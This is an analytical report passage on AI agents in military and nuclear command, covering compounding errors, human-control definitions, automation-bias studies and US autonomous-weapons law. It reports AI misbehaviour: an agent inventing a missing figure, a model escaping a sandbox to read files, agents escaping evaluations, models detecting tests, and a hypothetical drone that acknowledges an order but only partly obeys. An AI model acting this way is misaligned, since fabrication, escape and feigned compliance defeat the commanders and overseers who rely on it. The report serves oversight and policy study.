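In a military version, a search agent cannot reach the database of vehicle movements and makes up a plausible number. An assessment agent treats the number as a real count and reports that the enemy is dispersing its missiles. A third agent raises the readiness of nearby forces. The enemy's satellites detect this, and its own agents report that an attack may be coming. The enemy then disperses its missiles, and the first side takes this as confirmation of the made-up number.

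Investigators would struggle to find the cause, because each agent recorded only its own part and acted reasonably on the information it received.

The agencies suggest having agents check one another's work. Several agents would have to approve a moderate-risk action, and a person would also have to approve a high-risk one. This will catch some random mistakes, but agents built on the same model may all approve the same error.

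### Reliability over 500 steps

An agent can also fail at a long task through ordinary small errors. If it gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time and errors are independent, it has about a 39 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in a 500-step task.

| Reliability per step | 50 steps | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
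| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

To complete 99 per cent of 500-step tasks without an error, the agent could make only about one mistake in 50,000 steps.

In practice, errors are seldom independent and tend to cluster, because one wrong note can cause several more mistakes. If the 99.9 per cent agent made the same total number of errors but always in groups of ten, about 95 per cent of its tasks would be free of errors. Each of the others would typically contain ten mistakes, which might support one another and make the result look more convincing. Many errors are also harmless, and an agent may notice and correct some of them. The 61 per cent figure is therefore a benchmark for long tasks rather than a forecast.

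Human staff probably make more than one mistake in every thousand steps. But they work slowly, and colleagues see much of the work before it is finished. An agent that completes 500 steps in a few minutes leaves colleagues far fewer chances to catch a mistake. If a separate check caught nine errors in ten, the share of error-free tasks would rise from 61 to 95 per cent, provided the checker did not tend to miss the same errors as the agent.

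### Are isolation, narrow permissions and testing enough?

Engineers can reasonably respond to most of these dangers by keeping the agent on a network with no outside connections, giving it only the permissions its task requires, and testing it thoroughly before anyone relies on it. Xu and colleagues themselves propose isolation as a remedy.

Narrow permissions probably help most because they still work when the model misbehaves. For example, an agent without permission to send alerts cannot send a false one, even if it misreads something or is hijacked. The agencies recommend giving agents only the access each task requires, issuing credentials that expire when the task is done, and barring agents from changing their own privileges.

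Permissions are hard to keep narrow. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts to save trouble, and reviews it only once, at the start. A headquarters in a crisis would be under far more pressure to do the same. If the agent stops every few minutes to request access, someone will be tempted to grant all of it. The Federation of American Scientists recommends starting with lower-risk uses such as maintenance, and warns of "function creep" into more sensitive decisions.

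Isolation makes it harder for an agent to reach outside systems, and for outsiders to reach the agent. But it does not keep out prompt injection if the agent's job is to read intercepted messages, because the harmful text arrives through an approved channel. The isolation itself can also have flaws. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it, though Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) notes that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems after several agents escaped from evaluations in the summer of 2026. She argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do.

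Testing is the weakest of the three for rare failures. Models can recognise when they are being tested, and they can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The agencies add that current evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small wording changes and only partly capture real conditions. They conclude that these gaps make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

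The agencies recommend isolation, narrow permissions and testing, and still advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". One of them, the US National Security Agency, is part of the Pentagon, whose own AI strategy had called four months earlier for agents in battle management and targeting. It is hard to describe targeting as low-risk or non-sensitive, although the guidance is general advice that does not bind military commanders, and the agencies present it as provisional until security practices and standards mature.

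The three safeguards are enough for some military tasks. An agent that looks for faults in a missile silo's power supply could run on an isolated network and write only to a list of suggested inspections. If technicians kept up their regular inspections, most of its mistakes would only waste some of their time. Redirecting a warning satellite is harder to judge. Staff can reverse the order within minutes, and that delay is acceptable on most days but could be disastrous during a missile's half-hour flight. An alert that moves forces is worse still, because recalling the forces doesn't undo what an enemy has already seen.

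The agencies want a person to approve each such action in advance, and they want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. The list has to be short, because approving all 500 steps of a long task at 30 seconds each would take more than four hours. So the officer would approve the alert without reviewing the steps that led to it, including the one that changed "probably fuelled" to "fuelled".

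## What counts as human control

An officer who approves an alert without seeing the steps behind it is "in the loop" by the usual definition, but may control very little. Governments, lawyers and engineers use several terms for human control, and a system can meet the definition of one but not another.

### The competing definitions

With a human in the loop, a machine waits until a person approves its action. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene in time, perhaps because nobody is watching or the radio link has failed. These terms describe only whether and when a person can intervene, not what the person knows, how much time they have, or whether they can realistically refuse.

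Supporters of "meaningful human control" want to close that gap. The idea has been central to international talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross asks for significant human control over two critical functions, selecting targets and attacking them. A 2024 UN report on states' views has a longer list of requirements. Operators need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with international law. They must be able to limit the targets, area, duration and scale of an attack, change the mission, and switch the system off.

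Russia rejects the term "meaningful human control", calling any notion of "meaningful" control inappropriate. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defines meaningful human control as direct oversight of a system's actions and the ability to intervene in them. It proposes replacing the term with "meaningful human command", arguing that close control limits what an autonomous system can do.

The United States mostly avoids the word "control". Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment well before a weapon strikes, for example by choosing a homing missile, its search area and its launch time. Defenders of this wording say that "in the loop" wrongly suggests constant contact with a weapon from launch to impact, which is nearly impossible. But the wording is vague,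 and two officers can sincerely disagree about what level is appropriate.

All these terms were developed for weapons that select or attack targets. Nuclear command needs a further distinction between control over the launch decision and control over the information behind it. A president can be the only person able to order a launch and still base that decision on a page an AI agent wrote. Shanahan thinks governments can ban automated launch authority fairly easily, and that AI's hidden influence on intelligence is the subtler danger. The American promise of a human in the loop covers both kinds of control in principle, but Su and colleagues note that states have not yet fully specified which actions must remain under human control.

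### One patrol, four verdicts

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) sets out a design for Brazil's armed forces in which specialised agents combine information, assess the situation and suggest countermeasures. A person then chooses among the options. According to the proposal, this preserves "meaningful human control over the highest-impact decisions". Nobody has built the system yet, but the proposal suggests naval patrol as one test case.

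Suppose such a system detects an unidentified ship heading for an oil platform. The agents query the radar and a database of past attacks, but not the harbour office, where staff know that the ship's radio and steering have failed. They offer the commander three options: fire warning shots, disable the engine or sink the ship. The commander has four minutes to decide and chooses to disable the engine.

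| Definition | Satisfied? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Yes | No weapon fires until the commander chooses |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Arguably | The commander weighs three options and rejects the most violent |
| Meaningful human control | Doubtful | The commander can stop the attack but lacks the fact that would be a reason to |
| Control over the information | No | The agents chose which sources to query and which options to list |

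*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes how an agent that chooses its sources takes over part of the decision, because the commander can reason only from what the agent collected. According to the paper, authority often shifts this way without anyone in the organisation deciding that it should.

### What makes an approval worth having

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that human authority is effective only if people's choices shape the outcome. This suggests testing any approval step by asking whether the person would have refused a bad proposal. If not, the step only delays the decision and records who approved it.

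Five conditions follow from that test:

- Information: the person sees evidence that would look different if the proposal were wrong.
- Time: the person can examine that evidence before the deadline.
- Competence: the person understands the evidence and knows how the system tends to fail.
- Authority to refuse: the person can say no without being overruled automatically or punished for the delay.
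- A workable alternative: there is something else to do after a refusal, such as waiting for another sensor.

A person can sign an order even when none of these conditions holds. The signature shows who approved the order and when, which is useful to investigators, but it is not evidence that the person could have recognised a mistake or acted on it.

Meeting four of the conditions doesn't make up for missing the fifth. An expert with an hour to decide can still approve the wrong building if the only photograph is eight years old. In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a score for human control over military agents based on the same idea. The score is the lowest of six measures rather than their average. The measures include how far corrections change an agent's behaviour and how long ago the agent last reported. The proposal is untested, but taking the minimum seems right.

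### Experiments on automation bias

A person who has the evidence may still defer to the machine out of automation bias. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest military experiment. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they completed ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The advice supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, described as either well tested or still in training.

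Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Some knowledge of AI seems to make people trust its advice more than little or no knowledge does. These figures measure reliance rather than error, since changing an answer is right when the advice is correct.

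Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age and education. The comparison used AI advice in the easier rounds, where people could check it against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those figures include trials in which the advice was right; when it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

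This is fairly good evidence that the cadets were harder to mislead, though it doesn't show that their training was the reason. They were better at the task in practice, scoring 77 per cent against the other group's 52, but they were still harder to mislead after a statistical adjustment for that. The paper's finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials is much less convincing, because the number of trials suggests that the figure includes people who had already given the correct answer and so had no reason to switch.

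Wrong advice reduced accuracy far more in a task that takes expert judgment. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

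Studies with language models show the same pattern. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent, while those given recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none.

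*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) compared people solving reasoning problems with and without an optional AI assistant, whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. Across 1,372 participants, those with the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without it when the AI was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Having the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. Neither time pressure nor payment for correct answers removed the effect. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's podcast and magazine, that people who consulted the AI adopted its wrong answers more than 80 per cent of the time.

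Explaining the AI's reasoning does not reliably help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations and that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to check. Changing the order of work looks more promising. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17 points when the model was right, but gave no clear benefit when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people worked on parts of a problem without seeing the model's answers. A headquarters could apply this with little effort by having officers write down their own assessment before they open the agent's.

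None of these experiments involved serving officers in a crisis. Officers know their equipment better than the participants knew theirs, but they also have more to fear from being slow.

### Four hard cases

#### An officer who distrusts a warning

Petrov had only an unconfirmed alarm and a hunch when he reported in 1983 that the alarm was false. An officer in his position today might also have a fluent AI assessment that rates an attack as likely. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice made people less willing to withhold judgment, even though the advice was usually wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. This matters in missile warning because "I don't know yet" is often the correct report.

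Under the in-the-loop definition, human control is unchanged as long as the officer still has to confirm the warning. The five conditions show what the officer needs, above all a direct sensor feed and permission to report low confidence without proving that the alarm is false.

Operators can also be wrong to distrust a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. An officer therefore needs a way to find out whether the machine or their own judgment is wrong, as well as the right to overrule the machine.

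#### A defensive gun that must fire in seconds

A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last three kilometres to a ship in ten seconds. Close-in guns such as the American Phalanx can detect, track and shoot at such missiles automatically, because a crew that had to approve each burst would often be too late. In automatic mode, nobody is in the loop, and a person on the loop has little time to intervene.

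Most people would still say that the captain controls the gun. The captain decides when to switch it to automatic, knows that it fires only at fast objects approaching the ship, and can keep friendly aircraft away. That satisfies the parts of the UN list about limits on targets, area and time. It fits the Red Cross standard less well, because the gun selects the object it attacks. So two versions of "meaningful human control" can lead to different conclusions about a weapon that navies have used for decades.

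The captain's control depends on those limits working in practice. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence batteries contributed to three deaths, partly because automated identification failed and partly because crews habitually relied on the automatic settings. Patriot covers a much larger area than a ship's gun, and friendly aircraft fly in that area. Setting limits in advance gives adequate control when almost everything that fits the target description is a threat. No such description exists for a nuclear launch, where the hard part is deciding whether there is an attack.

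#### A drone swarm that loses its operator

A person supervising a drone swarm by radio is on the loop only until the enemy jams the signal. After that, the operator cannot stop the drones or tell them what has changed. Sahoo proposes that agents check in at fixed intervals, every 15 minutes in one example, and that an agent that misses a check-in take only actions that can be undone. For example, it could keep watching a river crossing but could not attack it.

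This rule rewards jamming. If a swarm stops attacking whenever it loses contact, an enemy can defend itself with a transmitter, so commanders will want permission for the swarm to continue. They can compare the swarm to an artillery shell, which nobody can recall either, but the gunner chooses where the shell will land, and it lands within a minute or so. A swarm that hunts for an hour chooses its own targets after its operator's information has gone out of date. Letting it finish an attack on a fixed target that a person had already selected would keep most of the military benefit. Letting it look for new targets would leave a person in control of little more than the search area.

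#### A staff that approves 1,000 targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. One officer approving 1,000 targets in turn, without sleeping, would have about 86 seconds for each. Critics often use figures like this to argue that human review could not have been real.

The pace of strikes alone is not enough to establish whether anyone examined a target properly, because reviewers can work in parallel. If 50 reviewers split 1,000 targets over 24 hours, each would handle 20 and have 72 minutes per target working around the clock, or 36 minutes working a 12-hour shift. Planners can also review many targets long before a war begins.

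A better question is what the reviewers had in front of them. They would need to see:

- the newest image of the site, with its date;
- evidence from a source that the targeting software had not already summarised;
- anything in other databases that contradicts the military label;
- who is likely to be there at the planned hour;
- the expected effects of the weapon on nearby buildings.

The school in Minab shows why the information a reviewer has matters more than the time allowed for review. A reviewer with 72 minutes might well have approved the strike if they had only the main database, which lacked the analysts' 2019 note that the site had changed. A recent photograph of the painted walls and football pitch could have given a reviewer enough reason to refuse it within five minutes.

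Reviewers also get used to approving. Someone who has just checked nineteen valid targets is in much the same position as the radiologists after ten correct suggestions. A commander could test for this by slipping in a few targets known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers reject.

### When human approval is worse than a machine

Some engineers conclude from such results that a good automated check is safer than a tired person. The best evidence for this comes from software development. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. In a test of dangerous commands described by the website Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6 per cent), while an automated classifier caught 89 per cent. People caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after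 50 or more requests.

On those figures, adding the human reviewers to the classifier would raise the share caught to only about 90.5 per cent, if people and software made mistakes independently. Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted runs, and a full comparison would also have to count the safe commands that the reviewers and the classifier each block. But the gap is very large, and it fits the other experiments.

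Lawyers and ethicists can reply that approval also serves to keep people accountable. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. People have to answer for those judgments, and a court cannot try a classifier. Su and colleagues cite the French defence ministry's ethics committee, which wants clear chains of responsibility whatever functions AI performs.

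This reply is right about responsibility, but it doesn't justify every approval step. A reviewer who signs without being able to recognise a mistake takes the blame for a decision that other people effectively made. Responsibility belongs with those who could have changed the outcome, who may include the commander who chose the software, set its error threshold and decided how many reviewers to employ.

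Testers could show that the classifier was better because they had 1,053 commands they knew to be dangerous. Nobody has a comparable set of real nuclear attacks, so nobody could show that software judges them better than officers do. Letting software block an action is also very different from letting it authorise one. For most offensive strikes, armed forces could require both a person's approval and an automated check, so that either could stop the attack. Blocking is much less safe for a defensive gun, because the ship can be sunk if the gun doesn't fire.

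### Why agents strain every definition

All the definitions depend on an identifiable action that a person can approve, watch or judge. That action is harder to identify with an agent, because the person approves a goal and the agent chooses the actions later. For example, an officer who asks an agent whether a missile brigade is preparing to launch has approved the search. If the agent never opens the exercise calendar, the officer has not approved that omission and may never learn of it.

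*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* separates command, which sets the intent and starting conditions, from control, which adjusts them as events unfold. An officer using an agent keeps command but can easily lose control. Being "on the loop", able to monitor the agent and intervene, means little if the agent takes 500 steps in a few minutes. A rule about "the use of force" may not apply to an agent that only searched and summarised.

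A commander's correction can also fail to change what an agent does. In a hypothetical scenario by Sahoo, an enemy feeds false sensor data to eight surveillance drones, and the commander orders them to ignore the resulting target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere, because the rest of its evidence still points to the target. A log would still record that the drone accepted the order. Sahoo argues that command responsibility collapses when orders stop changing outcomes.

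Users also choose to give up step-by-step approval. A summary of an Anthropic study, reproduced by the investment society CFA UK, reports that new users let the coding agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, so they seem to be moving from being in the loop to being on the loop. That may be sensible for software, where a programmer can usually undo a mistake.

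One possible remedy is to have people review plans instead of steps. Hyrax reports that the coding agent's users rejected 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of its individual requests, which suggests that they read plans much more carefully. An officer could review a one-page plan listing the databases to be searched, and would have a fair chance of noticing that six months of imagery would be more useful than 48 hours. But the agent writes its plan before it knows whether a database will time out or two reports will conflict, and the missile-brigade agent made its worst choices after that point.

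The agent could also stop and ask when something unexpected happens. According to the CFA UK summary, the coding agent paused for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This helps when the model flags a doubt, but once the missile-brigade agent had shortened "probably fuelled" to "fuelled", its notes no longer showed any uncertainty for it to ask about.

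## United States rules on autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

The United States has rules on human judgment in the use of force, but the most detailed are the easiest to change. A statute binds the Pentagon until Congress amends it. A presidential memorandum lasts until the president or a successor replaces it. A departmental directive binds the armed services, but Pentagon leaders can rewrite it or grant exceptions.

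| Rank | Main texts | What they do | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National Defense Authorization Acts (NDAAs) for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Require reports on autonomous weapons; state a policy on AI and nuclear weapons | Congress |
| Presidential policy | Memorandum NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Orders faster adoption of AI and an update of the directive | The president |
| Departmental directive | Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) | Sets design, testing and approval rules for autonomous weapons | The Pentagon |

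The law of war also binds the Pentagon, whatever these texts contain. On autonomous weapons, Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to provide information, and these requirements do not stop it from building or using a weapon. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces how the requirements grew. The fiscal 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act added yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. The 2026 act requires notice whenever the Pentagon waives the directive's rules.

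### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets that a person has selected.

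Defense Department policy requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", which commanders can exercise before launch. Defense officials have often told worried audiences that a human will always be in the loop. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) points out that this has never been the department's policy.

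The engineering rules require a weapon to work against an enemy who adapts to it. It must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request input from the operator. The controls must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. That would be hard with a language model that answers the same question differently each time it runs.

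For AI agents, the exclusions matter most. The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines or any autonomous system that isn't a weapon system. The agent that shortened "probably fuelled" to "fuelled" is not a weapon, so the Pentagon could let it redirect a warning satellite or alert other commands without review under the directive. The directive also doesn't cover an agent built to attack an enemy's computer network.

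Targeting software fits the Pentagon's rules least well. If a program finds, labels and ranks a building as a target and proposes a missile, and an officer then approves the strike, the missile is semi-autonomous at most. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole kill chain, including the software, as a weapon system. That would bring programs like Maven under the rules written for the missiles they direct.

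### The senior review, the exemptions and the waiver

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

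Four groups of weapons skip this review, although they still go through the ordinary acquisition process:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend bases and crewed ships, aircraft or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
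- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

The second exemption covers a ship's close-in gun but not a swarm that hunts for missile launchers and chooses its own targets, so the swarm would need both approvals.

An approved weapon might need another review by the three officials after a software update. A modified weapon requires a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for new models to reach the military within 30 days of their public release. If a weapon relied on such a model, someone would have to decide every few months whether the replacement was different enough to require a new review.

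Basumallik and colleagues explain that any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the review for an "urgent military need". Since the fiscal 2026 act, the Pentagon has had 30 days to tell the congressional defence committees about each waiver, with its reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. Congress therefore learns of a waiver after it is granted, possibly when the weapon has already been in combat for weeks. Basumallik and colleagues add that nothing requires a further notice if a six-month waiver is extended to three years.

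These rules do not ban autonomous weapons. According to Lawfare, the directive neither prohibits nor permits any specific type of system, and only sets out when a system needs extra scrutiny. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many Pentagon colleagues wrongly believed autonomous weapons were prohibited, while campaigners seemed to think the department was secretly stockpiling them.

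Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the review is or how often it rejects proposals. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not disclose which systems had gone through it. Human Rights Watch (2023) credited the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 with adding design constraints and review requirements but criticised its changes to definitions.

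### Did the Pentagon revise the directive in 2026?

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and required a review every year after that. No revised version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest on public record. The Pentagon could have changed its rules without publishing them, because the fiscal 2024 defense authorization act requires only a briefing to Congress.

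The memorandum gives some idea of what a revision might contain. It blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI. It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop would satisfy that definition, and a person who reviews the system's logs the next day might too. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that accountability rests with the military chain of command instead of external regulators.

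A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat, warned Hegseth that a rushed update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it fielded weapons faster, shortened testing or limited commanders' use of judgment. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more modest update of the definitions because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

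### The promise of a human in the nuclear loop

The United States has made separate commitments on nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions ..." to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This was executive policy, so a later president could drop it.

The word "informing" extends the promise to missile warning and strike options, and "stop" extends it to an order to cease fire. Covering that order matters if communications are failing and software controls which messages get through. But nobody has publicly defined which actions are "critical", and an officer could satisfy the promise by forwarding an agent's summary without reading the reports behind it.

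Congress put a narrower version into the fiscal 2025 act. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* quotes section 1638, under which AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Turning a launch key is one such action. A fully automatic version of Perimeter would be hard to reconcile with the section, but the section does not protect against a president deciding on the basis of a false assessment. It is also a statement of policy that says what "should" happen and does not prohibit anything.

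The present administration's position is less clear. General Cotton repeated the language of the 2022 review in his statement to the Senate in March 2025, two months after Trump took office. His testimony is good evidence of how Strategic Command saw its obligations, but it doesn't bind the president, and Cotton has since left the post.

NSPM-11 may have weakened the commitment. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 and an accompanying framework, which barred agencies from using AI to take humans out of the loop on nuclear weapons use. NSPM-11 rescinds that memorandum "and associated guidance", which on a plain reading includes the framework. NSPM-11's public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so the ban seems to have no public replacement, though the classified annex it ordered might restore it. Rescinding the framework would not show that anyone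 intends to automate a launch.

### The Senate text of June 2026

Several senators tried to put such rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act on 10 June, five days after the president's memorandum. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that most of the AI language came from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the Republican majority accepted it.

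The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". On its own, the new phrase is no clearer than the old one. The requirements that follow it have more substance:

- human operators can supervise the system and receive enough data to monitor it;
- they can intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe lets them take manual control;
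- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- the Pentagon keeps a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The records could help most after an accident. Months after the strike on the school in Minab, a military spokesperson could not say whether particular airstrikes had used AI. With a record of each target's data and logic, investigators could at least identify which database had supplied the wrong label. Near misses are also worth recording because they are much more common than disasters. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 led to better checks partly because the Pentagon investigated them and Congress published what it learned.

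The draft would also turn the directive's senior review into law and add criteria for testing. It would make the Pentagon's test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work in realistic conditions, in a year when the Pentagon had proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft does not directly address the waiver, so the Pentagon could argue that the deputy secretary can still set the review aside.

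The draft isn't hostile to autonomous weapons. It largely endorses them, and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The House set looser requirements for the rules but named more of the software they must cover. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* gives the Pentagon a year to update the directive and related policies. In the subcommittee's version from May, the update has to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including planning software and programs that develop targets or recommend attacks. Maven fits that description, and so would many agents. The Pentagon would write the standards itself and could keep existing programs running in the meantime. A neighbouring section sets a goal of deploying new AI systems within 30 days of their public release.

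### Launching, targeting and warning

The Senate draft would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought a similar ban in 2023. If enacted, the draft would be stronger than the 2025 statement of policy, which prohibits nothing, and stronger than the posture review, which a new president could drop without Congress.

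Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill on 2 June that would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting. The Senate committee left that part out.

The difference between the Senate's ban and Gillibrand's could affect which options a president sees. Suppose a planning program compares thousands of combinations of targets and warheads and gives the president three. The president picks one, and crews carry out the launch. The Senate's ban would probably allow this because a person made the launch decision. But if the program underestimated the risk of hitting a city next to one of the targets, all three options could share the error. Gillibrand's ban would keep AI out of the process of narrowing the options.

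Neither ban clearly reaches missile warning, where AI is already in use.

| Text | Warning and intelligence | Planning and targeting | Decision to launch | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Human in the loop, if the action is "critical" | Human in the loop, if the action is "critical" | The president decides | Human in the loop, if the action is "critical" |
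| Fiscal 2025 act | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Assumes the president decides | AI should not compromise "positive human actions" |
| Senate draft, June 2026 | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | AI banned | Unclear |

"Probably" is necessary because the Senate's wording could also cover software that supplies the information behind a decision, since such software is arguably used "for" that decision. The committee is unlikely to have meant this, because it would include early-warning software that the Pentagon relies on today.

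In the earlier example of the ambiguous flash, an agent's mistaken note could still make a false warning more convincing, and the president could order a launch because of it. Neither the 2025 act nor the Senate draft clearly forbids any step in that sequence. Only the posture review's word "informing" might have helped, if anyone had considered a regional headquarters' intelligence report critical to a nuclear decision.

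### The negotiated text of 8 December

The House passed its bill on 22 July, and negotiators then combined it with the Senate committee's bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the combined bill on 8 December, but its announcement doesn't list the AI provisions that survived. It is not yet clear whether the bill still includes the nuclear launch ban, the incident repository or the rules on intervention and records.

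The opening titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contain only narrow provisions on autonomy, such as standards for defence against small drones and requirements for uncrewed ships. This is weak evidence that the broader rules were dropped, because the House had put its own AI policy in a much later title on cyberspace. The text was still a bill on that date and would bind the Pentagon only if both chambers passed it and the president signed it.

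### Testing AI before it enters nuclear command

Even if AI is banned from making launch decisions, the Pentagon must still decide which AI systems are good enough to use for warning and planning. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a standard risk assessment to guide that choice. Strategic Command, the Pentagon's policy and research offices, and the agency that maintains the nuclear warheads would write it together. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it.

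The assessment would have three parts. Testers would measure how often a model invents facts when given data like that in the real system. They would observe operators using the model while tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also stage attacks on the model and its operators together, to see whether either detects a planted instruction or corrupted data. Scrutiny would increase with the stakes, so a model that helps to interpret a possible attack would face more of it than one that predicts how warheads age.

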